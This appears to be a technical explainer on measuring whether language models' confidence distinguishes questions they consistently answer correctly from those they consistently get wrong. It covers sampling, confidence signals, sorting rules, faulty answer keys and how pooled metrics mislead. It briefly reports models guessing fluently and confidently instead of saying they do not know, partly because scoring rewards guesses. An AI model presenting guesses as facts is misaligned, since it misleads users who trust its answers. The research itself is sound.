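# Testing whether language models can tell questions they answer reliably from questions they consistently get wrong

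## What is being tested, and the ideas needed to follow it

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer factual questions fluently whether or not the answer is true, and researchers want to know whether a model's confidence can distinguish true answers from false ones. One way to test this is to ask a model the same questions many times, pick out those it always gets right and those it always gets wrong, and compare its confidence on the two sets.

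In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from 2023, which European country has fado as its national music. It correctly answered Portugal each time. They also asked it what the protein STARD10 does. STARD10 transfers lipids, but the model described it as inhibiting a signalling pathway in one answer, regulating the cell's internal skeleton in another, and suppressing genetic recombination in a third. A model could also be consistently wrong, for example by naming Sydney instead of Canberra as the capital of Australia on all fifteen attempts.

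"Portugal" and "Sydney" look alike to a user. One who doubts either answer and asks again gets the same answer in the same assured tone, and will probably be reassured. The STARD10 answers contradict one another, so asking a second time is enough to raise suspicion. Many automatic error detectors rely on such contradictions. Farquhar and colleagues built one, and they say it does not help with answers that are systematically wrong, for instance because the training text repeats a common misconception.

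Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error, such as "Sydney", as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same on every repeated attempt. Wrong answers that differ from attempt to attempt are scattered errors. For example, when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. That question belongs in the consistently wrong set, which contains the questions a model gets wrong in all or nearly all attempts. The fado question belongs in the consistently right set. A model's confidence gap is the difference between its mean confidence on the two sets. Because the wrong set can contain both kinds of error, the gap could come entirely from scattered errors, in which case it would not show that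 the model is less confident in self-consistent errors like "Sydney".

A model could reply that it does not know, but models often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to the way developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so guessing raises a model's expected score. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

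### Why the same question gets different answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This random selection, called sampling, is the main reason that one question can get several answers. The selection matters little when one token has nearly all the probability, but when several tokens have a fair share, an early pick can change the whole answer.

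Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If token *i* has probability *pᵢ* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*).

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and the leading token has 99.9% at 0.1. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy sampling. How often an answer repeats therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chose. Tan and colleagues looked for self-consistent errors at temperature 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled repeated answers at temperature 1 and used a single answer at 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer.

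Even at temperature 0, commercial services do not always return the same text twice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order of additions. When two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one is chosen. Repeating a question at temperature 0 is therefore a poor way to find out how settled an answer is, because any variation comes from the load on the server.

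Researchers do not always control the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores any temperature a user sends.

### Four signals of confidence

Nobody can observe a model's confidence directly, so each study measures a proxy for it. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* that these proxies capture different aspects of a model's behaviour and do not necessarily measure a single underlying belief. Four of these proxies recur throughout the research.

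Answer probability is the probability the model gave to the words it wrote. For a whole answer, this is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler version, the probability of the first token alone. All these versions mix up uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability between them, so a model can strongly favour Paris as the answer and still give each phrasing a modest probability. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each option has its own letter.

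Agreement between repeated answers avoids it too, provided that the comparison is between meanings. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used, works in three steps. The researcher samples several answers, ten in their main experiments. A second program then sorts the answers into groups, putting two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally the researcher computes the entropy of the groups,

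SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*),

where *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. In the simplest variant that is just the share of sampled answers that fall in the group. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The grouping can go wrong: when Farquhar and colleagues asked for the launch date of a television service, some answers gave the full date and others only the year, and the method counted the two as different meanings.

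Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, use a related measure for multiple-choice questions, which they call output consistency. They divide the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1. The measure is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Another way to test consistency is to reword the question instead of sampling repeated answers to the same wording. Bao and colleagues rewrote each problem in seven ways that kept its meaning, and counted how many of the 21 possible pairs of answers matched. Qwen3-8B solved one mathematics problem correctly in its original wording, but on the rewritten versions it answered E (the right option) twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer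 twice, so only 4 of the 21 pairs matched.

Measures of agreement don't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a model that always names "Sydney" as Australia's capital gets the best possible score, as does one that always names "Canberra".

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when a researcher shows it a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the measure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They also tried showing the model a batch of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. They point out that in this set-up a model cannot tell text it wrote from text somebody else supplied. P(True) is thus a judgement about a claim, and the model could make the same judgement about an answer from another source.

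Stated confidence is the level of confidence a model outputs when asked for one. Bao and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, for one of five labels running from "very sure" to "very unsure". This is the only one of the four signals that an ordinary user of a chat system normally sees. Because it is generated text, a stated confidence of 90% may not match the probabilities that produced the answer.

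Researchers can ask for a model's confidence before or after it answers, and the two test different abilities. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), short for "probability that I know", from the question alone, with the share of sampled answers that were correct as the target. Yax and colleagues also ask beforehand, arguing that confidence then reflects whether the model knows the answer rather than whether it can verify one it has been shown. P(True) is always measured after the answer, while stated confidence can be requested before or after. The timing matters most when comparing models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran their tests both with and without showing the answer, because a model that knows more facts can judge another model's answer by knowing the right one, which is not self-knowledge.

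### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, however high or low that confidence is overall. Psychologists who study people's judgements of their own performance make the same distinction but call discrimination "sensitivity", as Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Metacognition in LLMs*.

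The usual score for discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Good calibration can hide a complete failure on firm errors. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, with these results on a single attempt at each:

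| Behaviour over repeated attempts | Questions | Right on this attempt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer every time | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| Same wrong answer every time | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Answers vary | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The model gave 80% confidence to 100 answers, and 80 of them were right. It gave 20% confidence to the other 100, and 20 were right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC over all the questions is also respectable. The model gave the higher confidence to 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. A random right answer therefore has higher confidence than a random wrong one 64% of the time and the same confidence 32% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.80.

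But the model's confidence is 80% both on the 80 questions it always gets right and on the 20 where it repeats one wrong answer, so the confidence gap between these two sets is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. All the apparent self-knowledge came from the questions on which its answers vary, where a user could have spotted trouble by asking twice.

Conversely, a model that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one would have very poor calibration but an AUROC of 1, because its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Users would not notice the gap of two percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues describe AUROC as "indifferent to calibration" because a model can score well on it while being badly calibrated.

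### Three explanations of a confidence gap

If a model is less confident on the questions it consistently gets wrong, one explanation is that it has knowledge of its own limits. For example, something inside it may register whether it recalled a fact, which an observer who had only the question could not work out. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) call this privileged knowledge in *Masked by Consensus*. They describe a model's internal state after reading a question as having a public part, which any model could work out from the question, and a private part, which belongs to that model alone. Xiao and colleagues observe that much work on confidence takes the private part for granted, and they see no obvious reason to. A human forecaster can correct for habitual overconfidence by keeping a record of past predictions, but a language model generally has no such record, so it is unclear why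 it should be the best judge of its own answers.

A gap could also arise if the model were relying only on its own consistency. Yax and colleagues explain that this would be easy to mistake for an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a model that is good at a subject consistently gives the right answer, so its consistency predicts its accuracy fairly well. That prediction fails when the model consistently gives a wrong answer. A model that relied only on consistency should be just as confident of "Sydney" as of "Portugal". It might still show a gap, either because the wrong set includes scattered errors or because the model gives its repeated wrong answers slightly less consistently than its repeated right ones. An answer with a 95% chance on each attempt will appear all fifteen times in 46% of cases, and in those cases an experimenter can't distinguish it from an answer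 with a 99.9% chance. To rule this explanation out, the experimenter has to find a gap between right and wrong answers that the model gives equally consistently.

The model may instead have a sense of which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues noted in a footnote to their own results that a model trained to predict its success could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" A question about an obscure protein looks risky to anyone, and *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that stated confidence partly follows how famous a question's subject is. Bao and colleagues define difficulty as the share of a reference group of models that get a question wrong, leaving out the model under study. A model may still be confident about a question that most others get wrong, or unsure about one that most get right.

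One way to test whether a model's confidence depends on private knowledge is to have a second model predict which questions the first will answer correctly. Equally accurate predictions would suggest that the first model's confidence does not require private knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this test is weaker than it looks because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the second model may be drawing on private knowledge of its own that also fits the first. They therefore look at questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. General difficulty cannot explain that difference, because both models face the same question.

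## How questions are sorted into consistently right and consistently wrong

Researchers must sort questions into the two sets before they can compare a model's confidence on them. They usually choose questions with checkable answers, ask each one several times, grade the answers, group those that mean the same thing, and apply a threshold.

The questions need short answers that a program can compare with an answer key. Many studies take questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, or Natural Questions, which contains queries people typed into Google. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from entries in the database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" They removed the roughly 4% of questions that had more than one correct answer. On such questions,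 a model could give a different correct answer each time, and a grader whose key listed only one would mark the others wrong.

The researcher then asks each question *k* times, without showing the model its earlier answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. The model gave the right answer, Blaenavon, once and answered Caerleon the other 29 times.

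Researchers grade each answer against the key, and some also group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Caerleon" and "It was Caerleon". Wrong answers need grouping only if the researchers want to tell self-consistent errors from scattered ones, and several studies skip this step. Questions then enter the consistently right or consistently wrong set if they meet its threshold, and those that meet neither threshold are left out of both. The Welsh question counts as consistently wrong if the threshold is the same wrong answer in at least half the attempts, but not if the threshold is no right answers, because one correct answer, "Blaenavon", rules it out.

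### Why every model needs its own sets

Models differ in what they know, even when they are about the same size. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) compared three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they divided the number of questions both models knew by the number at least one knew. This ratio was about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions, so more than a third of the Natural Questions items known to a pair were known to only one model. Repeated errors overlap far less. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

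In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether question sets sorted by one model's answers work for another model. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to decline questions it could not answer, then counted how often it either answered correctly or declined a question it could not answer. It did so on 75% of test questions after training on sets built from its own answers, 69% with sets built from Mistral's answers and 62% with Baichuan2's. The other models' sets contained more "unknown" questions, which made Llama decline more often and may explain part of the drop.

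The sets can also go out of date when developers train a model further. Gekhman and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2-S on facts that were new to it, continuing until it had memorised them all. It then correctly answered only 56% of the test questions in the category it had previously answered most reliably. Researchers therefore have to sort the questions again when they test a new version of a model.

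### Five published rules

Researchers have written sorting rules for different purposes, and their "wrong" sets contain different things. Gekhman and colleagues developed SliCK to find out which facts were new to a model. Cheng and colleagues built the Idk ("I don't know") dataset to train a model to decline to answer. In the table, a temperature of 0 means greedy answers.

| Rule | Answers per question | Temperature | Right set | Wrong set | Separates self-consistent from scattered errors? |
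|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues (SliCK) | 170: ten prompts, each with 1 greedy and 16 sampled answers | 0 and 0.5 | All 10 greedy answers right | None of the 170 right | No |
| Cheng and colleagues (Idk) | 10 | 1 | All 10 right | 9 or fewer right | No |
| Orgad and colleagues | 30 | 1 | At least half right | Same wrong answer in at least half | Yes |
| Tan and colleagues | 16: 1 greedy and 15 sampled | 0 and 0.5 | Greedy answer right | All 16 wrong, with the same meaning | Yes |
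| Simhi and colleagues (HACK) | 6: 1 greedy and 5 sampled | 0 and 0.5 | All 6 right | None of the 6 right | No |

Under the Idk rule, a question that the model answers correctly nine times in ten counts as unknown. This rule makes sense for training a cautious assistant, but it would be a poor way to build a set of questions the model consistently gets wrong, because the set would include many that the model usually gets right. Cheng and colleagues also tried lower thresholds, down to one right answer in ten.

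SliCK has four tiers. A fact is HighlyKnown if the greedy answer is right with all ten prompts, and MaybeKnown if it is right with only some of them. It is WeaklyKnown if the greedy answer is never right but at least one sampled answer is, and Unknown if none of the 170 answers is right. For PaLM 2-S, 24% of EntityQuestions was HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reduced SliCK to three tiers, for questions a model always, sometimes or never answers correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) kept all four tiers and used 20 prompts. In that study, 47% of facts were HighlyKnown and 16% were Unknown.

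The Unknown tier mixes scattered errors with repetitions of the same wrong answer. For one of its questions, "Where is Benedict located?", the answer key listed Hubbard County, and the model's scattered wrong answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. If a model answered "Sydney" 170 times when asked for the capital of Australia, that question would be in the same tier. The lowest category in HACK also mixes the two kinds of error, because it only requires that all six answers be wrong.

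Orgad and colleagues count how many different answers a model gives, how often the right one appears, and how often the most common wrong one appears. Besides consistently correct and consistently incorrect, their types include refusals, two competing answers that appear about equally often, and more than ten different answers. These types covered 96% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's errors on TriviaQA. The types can overlap. If a model gives one wrong answer in 15 of 30 attempts and 11 other answers in the rest, the question is both "consistently incorrect" and "many answers". The threshold of one half is also loose for a test of firm errors, because the model may have answered differently in up to half of its attempts.

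Tan and colleagues use the strictest rule for errors. All 16 answers, the greedy answer and 15 samples, must be wrong and mean the same thing, judged by mutual implication as in semantic entropy. But a question counts as answered correctly if the greedy answer is right, even if the samples disagree with it. The rule therefore compares perfectly consistent errors with right answers that may be less consistent, which puts any detector that relies on agreement at a disadvantage. Requiring the right answers to pass the same agreement test would remove this imbalance.

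Temperature also affects how a question is sorted. Mistral's odds of answering "Caerleon" rather than "Blaenavon" were about 29 to 1 at temperature 1. If the choice came down to a single token, the odds at temperature 0.5 would be 29² to 1, or 841 to 1. Fifteen samples would then all miss "Blaenavon" 98% of the time, compared with 60% at temperature 1. The model would therefore make more self-consistent errors at the lower temperature, even though its knowledge is the same.

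On TriviaQA, the three models tested by Simhi and colleagues got 65% to 67% of questions right in all six attempts and 29% to 32% wrong in all six, leaving less than 4% in between. In SliCK, the two middle tiers held 40% of the questions. The studies used different models and questions, but the difference may also come partly from what each study varied between attempts. Simhi and colleagues repeated one prompt at a low temperature, so their six answers were often near-copies. Gekhman and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt because they had found that the choice of examples affects the answer.

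### How many attempts are enough

A question can enter the wrong set by chance. If a model has probability *p* of answering correctly on each attempt, then the probability that it gives no right answer in *k* independent attempts is

(1 − *p*)^*k*.

The middle column of the next table gives the chance of zero right answers on a question that the model gets right 10% of the time. The last column gives the success rate at which zero right answers would still happen 5% of the time. By convention, a result of zero right answers rules out only success rates higher than this.

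| Attempts | Chance of no right answer when *p* = 10% | Success rate still compatible with no right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 39% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 15 | 21% | 18% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |

A model that answers a question wrong 30 times in a row could still have a true success rate close to 10% on it. The same problem affects the consistently right set, because a model that is wrong 10% of the time will get all ten attempts right in 35% of cases.

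This matters more when there are more borderline questions. Suppose a collection has 200 questions that a model never gets right and 100 that it gets right 10% of the time. Ten attempts per question would put about 35 of the borderline questions in the consistently wrong set, or about 15% of that set. Thirty attempts would put about four there, or 2%.

Orgad and colleagues chose 30 attempts per question by looking at how the results changed as they added attempts. For many questions on which the greedy answer was wrong, at least one sampled answer was right, and the share of questions with at least one right answer levelled off at around 30 attempts.

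If SliCK's 170 answers per question were independent, a result of zero correct would rule out success rates above about 2%, but they are not fully independent, because each prompt supplies 17 of them. Gekhman and colleagues tested their Unknown tier by training the model on other facts and then asking it the Unknown questions. It got at most 3.2% right, which suggests that the tier contained few facts the model knew. When they used fewer than ten prompts to sort the questions, the model later got more of the supposedly unknown ones right. Sorting by P(True), the probability the model gave to the true answer, also left more answerable questions among the "unknown" ones. In a study of confidence, sorting by P(True) would also be circular, because the researcher would be sorting the questions by the signal under test.

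Asking each question more times takes more computation, and Gekhman and colleagues needed over 15 million runs to sort their collection. A more efficient approach is to ask every question ten times, then ask another 20 times only if the first ten answers were all right or all wrong. Questions with mixed results can be dropped after the first ten attempts because they belong in neither set.

### Wrong answer keys

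Extra attempts do not help when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and the model gives the true answer to 27 of those on every attempt. The grader marks all of those attempts wrong. If the model also consistently answers 40 other questions incorrectly, the consistently wrong set holds 67 questions, including 27 (40%) that the model answered correctly.

These 27 questions make the confidence gap look smaller than it is. If the model's mean confidence is 95% on answers that are right and 75% on its real errors, the true gap is 20 percentage points. The 27 misplaced questions raise the wrong set's mean to 83%, so the researcher measures a gap of 12 points and underestimates how well the model recognises its errors. The problem is worse for better models. If another model also knew the answers to those 27 questions but made only ten real consistent errors,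 wrong keys would account for 27 of its 37 "errors", or 73%.

Real test collections have faults at this kind of rate. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 benchmarks, the standard collections that developers use to compare models. One question in SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, states that someone has 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags they have. The key gives 2. In a sample of 300 SVAMP questions, 3 had wrong keys and another 27 were so badly written that Vendrow and colleagues removed them. In 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of harder word problems, they found one wrong key and 26 bad questions, including one that describes a farm with ten stalls and then refers to "the twenty stalls". They removed a larger share of the reading-comprehension questions, 193 of 750, including "What isn't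 the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Only 2 of 270 high-school mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU were bad.

Such faults accounted for 48% of the errors that models appeared to make on GSM8K and 77% on SVAMP in single attempts. The share could be higher among questions that models consistently get wrong, because a wrong answer key marks a correct answer as an error every time, while a model may not repeat a careless slip. Real errors remained after the clean-up, and some were very regular. When asked which of two events happened second, three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, named the first event more than 85% of the time.

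To find the faults, Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions. This method misses a fault if all the models agree with the key, so their counts are minimums. Human checkers also make mistakes. Another team had already checked 100 questions by hand, and the two teams disagreed about one of them. Vendrow and colleagues found that a human expert had replaced that question's correct key with a wrong one.

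*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for suspicious answer keys with a statistical method from educational testing that relates the results on each question to the test-takers' ability. Of the questions it flagged, 81% had wrong or subjective keys, compared with 3% of the others. It also traces how mistakes spread when developers build new benchmarks out of old ones, so researchers can't assume that two benchmarks are independent checks on each other.

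The simplest remedy for a test of the confidence gap is to check the consistently wrong set by hand. In the invented example, that means reading 67 questions instead of 1,000. A sample of the consistently right set is also worth checking, because a model that has memorised a benchmark may repeat its wrong answer keys, and the grader will mark those answers right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* treats unusually close agreement with suspect keys as a possible sign of memorisation.

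### Grading mistakes

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong even when the answer key is right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 GSM8K questions as they appear in HELM, a framework for running many benchmarks in the same way. About 30 were invalid. Faulty grading caused 93% of those cases, while wrong keys and ambiguous questions caused about 3% each.

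Repeating the question does not average out these grading mistakes. If the key is "5" and a model always writes "five", a grader that demands an exact match will mark it wrong on every attempt, so the question will look like one the model consistently gets wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used exact matching and read 100 answers that it had marked wrong. Ten were not really wrong. Six of those were paraphrases of the key, and four were more or less specific than it. Simhi and colleagues found only one such case in 40. They had removed questions with long answers and limited the model to five tokens, which leaves less room for different wordings.

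Cheng and colleagues instead marked an answer right if the key appeared anywhere in it. They cite earlier work in which this method agreed with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and more than 80% of the time on Natural Questions. The method accepts longer answers, but it can also mark wrong answers right. For example, "Sydney, although some people think it is Canberra" would pass if the key were "Canberra". Orgad and colleagues reduced this risk by generally requiring the right answer to come before any wrong one.

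Tan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B compare each answer with the key and label it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its label differed from a human's in only 1 of 300 cases, which makes this the most accurate of the methods here, at least on the questions they used. They then dropped refusals such as "I don't know", which already signal uncertainty. Counting these as wrong answers would probably widen the confidence gap without showing anything about errors that the model presents as facts.

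The program can also make mistakes when grouping answers. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, and the rule Tan and colleagues used classifies an error as scattered if even one pair doesn't match. If the program wrongly separated one pair in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would misclassify 11% of self-consistent errors. Such mistakes are more likely when answers differ in detail. Asking for short answers in a fixed format makes both grading and grouping easier, and a researcher can read a sample of the "scattered" errors to see how many actually repeat the same answer.

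### Wording and the order of options

A model may answer consistently only as long as the prompt's wording stays the same. Simhi and colleagues repeated questions that their models had answered correctly six times out of six, using different instructions and one worked example instead of three. Between 3.7% and 13.9% of the answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the instructions. This happened even when the new instructions asked for accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses.

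Testing a question with only one prompt can also put it in the consistently wrong set even though the model can answer it correctly. With some sets of worked examples, PaLM 2-S named Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District in Belize, but with others it correctly named Punta Gorda.

The remedy is to vary the wording as well as repeat the question, as SliCK does with its ten prompts, and to keep only questions whose result holds across all the wordings. Recording which wording produced which answer also helps, because a model whose answers change only with the wording could give the same overall proportions of answers as a model whose answers vary even when the same wording is repeated.

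In multiple-choice questions, a model may also favour a position in the list. If a model has no knowledge of the answers and always picks the first of four options, and the order never changes, it will be consistently right on the quarter of questions whose right answer comes first and consistently wrong on the rest. Its confidence gap would be about zero, but this wouldn't measure how firmly it holds false beliefs, because it has none. To prevent this, the researcher can shuffle the options before each attempt and record the text of the chosen option instead of its letter. The model would then be right about a quarter of the time on every question, and after 15 attempts only about 1% of the questions would be in the consistently wrong set.

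## How the confidence gap is calculated and what can distort it

Once the questions are in two sets, the researcher needs a number for how much the model's confidence differs between them. The simplest is the difference between the means,

*G* = *m*₁ − *m*₂,

where *m*₁ is the mean confidence on the consistently right set and *m*₂ the mean on the consistently wrong set. A gap of 0.10 means that the model was on average ten percentage points more confident on the questions it gets right.

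Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size in psychology, divides this gap by the typical spread of confidence within the sets:

*d* = *G* / *s*, with *s*² = [(*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²] / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2).

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions in the two sets, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of confidence within them. A *d* of 1 means the gap is as large as the typical spread of confidence within a set.

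The third measure, AUROC, compares every question in one set with every question in the other:

AUROC = (*H* + ½*E*) / (*n*₁*n*₂),

where *H* is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence and *E* is the number of ties. If confidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sets, *d* determines the AUROC. A *d* of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, and a *d* of 1 to 0.76.

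The confidence gap, AUROC and Cohen's *d* can disagree completely. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who is 100% confident of every right answer and 99% confident of every wrong one. The gap is one percentage point and the AUROC is 1, but Cohen's *d* is undefined because confidence doesn't vary within either set, so the formula divides by zero.

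### When a model reports nearly the same confidence on everything

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had small models judge whether high-school students had shown that they understood a piece of mathematics, and state their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 100. Over 2,100 judgements, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three confidence values. Its mean confidence was 99.4% on cases where three human graders agreed and 98.0% on cases where they split. That gap of 1.4 points gives a *d* of 0.53, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap was more than five times as large, at 7.6 points, but its *d* was only about twice as large, at 1.16.

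These figures compare clear-cut cases with contested ones. The AUROC for telling right judgements from wrong ones was 0.68 for Gemini and 0.86 for Claude. Burleigh wanted to pass low-confidence cases to a larger model, but Gemini's confidence varied too little for this approach to match the larger model's accuracy at any cut-off.

*d* can overstate how well such a model separates the two sets of questions. Suppose a model states 100% confidence on 95% of its consistently right questions and on 80% of its consistently wrong ones, and 90% on the rest. With equally large sets, the gap is 1.5 points and *d* is 0.47, which would correspond to an AUROC of 0.63 if confidence followed a bell curve. The actual AUROC is 0.575, because 77% of the pairs are ties. A stated confidence of 90% is a useful warning, since four in five of those answers are wrong, but only a fifth of the wrong answers have it.

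Stated confidence clusters like this in larger models too. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on three sets of questions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. When Dai and Wang used a scale from 0 to 20 instead, confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better in every model. The measured gap therefore depends partly on the scale, so a comparison between models should use the same scale for all of them. It also helps to publish how often each model used each value, because none of the three measures shows when a model has used only three values.

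### Mixing self-consistent and scattered errors

A model's confidence may differ greatly between self-consistent errors and scattered ones. Suppose a model consistently answers 600 questions correctly with a mean confidence of 0.92, makes self-consistent errors on 100 questions with a mean of 0.88, and makes scattered errors on 150 questions with a mean of 0.45. The mean over all 250 questions with errors is 0.62, so the pooled gap is 0.30. The gap is 0.04 when only the self-consistent errors are counted.

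If the number of questions with scattered errors drops from 150 to 25 and nothing else changes, the mean over the wrong set rises to 0.79 and the pooled gap falls to 0.13, even though confidence within each group is the same as before. The other two measures also change. The table assumes that confidence in each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04.

| Consistently wrong set | Gap | Cohen's *d* | AUROC |
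|---|---|---|---|
| 100 self-consistent errors and 150 scattered | 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.90 |
| 100 self-consistent errors and 25 scattered | 0.13 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| 100 self-consistent errors only | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.76 |

The pooled gap is a weighted average of the gaps for the two kinds of error:

*G* = *w* × *G*(self-consistent) + (1 − *w*) × *G*(scattered),

where *w* is the share of self-consistent errors in the wrong set. The same holds for AUROC. In the example the two gaps are 0.04 and 0.47, and only *w* changes, from 40% to 80%.

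The last row also shows that a small gap can be useful if the standard deviation is small too. No user would notice a difference of four percentage points, but a program that compared the model's confidence across many questions could make some use of an AUROC of 0.76. If the standard deviation were 0.20 instead of 0.04, the same gap would give an AUROC of only 0.56.

This matters most when researchers compare weak models with strong ones. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Scattered errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A stronger model's wrong set therefore tends to contain a larger share of self-consistent errors. Suppose the first row of the table described a weak model and the second a strong one. The two would be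 equally confident on each kind of question, but the strong model would make fewer of the scattered errors, which are easy to spot. A researcher who looked only at the pooled gaps would wrongly conclude that the weak model had a better sense of its limits.

The remedy is to report a separate gap for each kind of error. A researcher who needs a single figure can give each kind a fixed weight. With equal weights, both models in the example have a gap of about 0.26. Tan and colleagues built one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with the same number of scattered errors, and paired each with the same number of right answers.

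### Mixing subjects

Pooling questions from several subjects can distort AUROC in a similar way, because the measure then also compares right answers in one subject with wrong answers in another. Suppose a model is 90% confident when right and 80% when wrong on trivia, and 60% when right and 50% when wrong on mathematics. The AUROC is 1 within each subject. If all four groups are equally large, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because every wrong trivia answer has higher confidence than every right mathematics answer. A second confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.80 in each subject would have a higher pooled AUROC if it used the same range of values in both.

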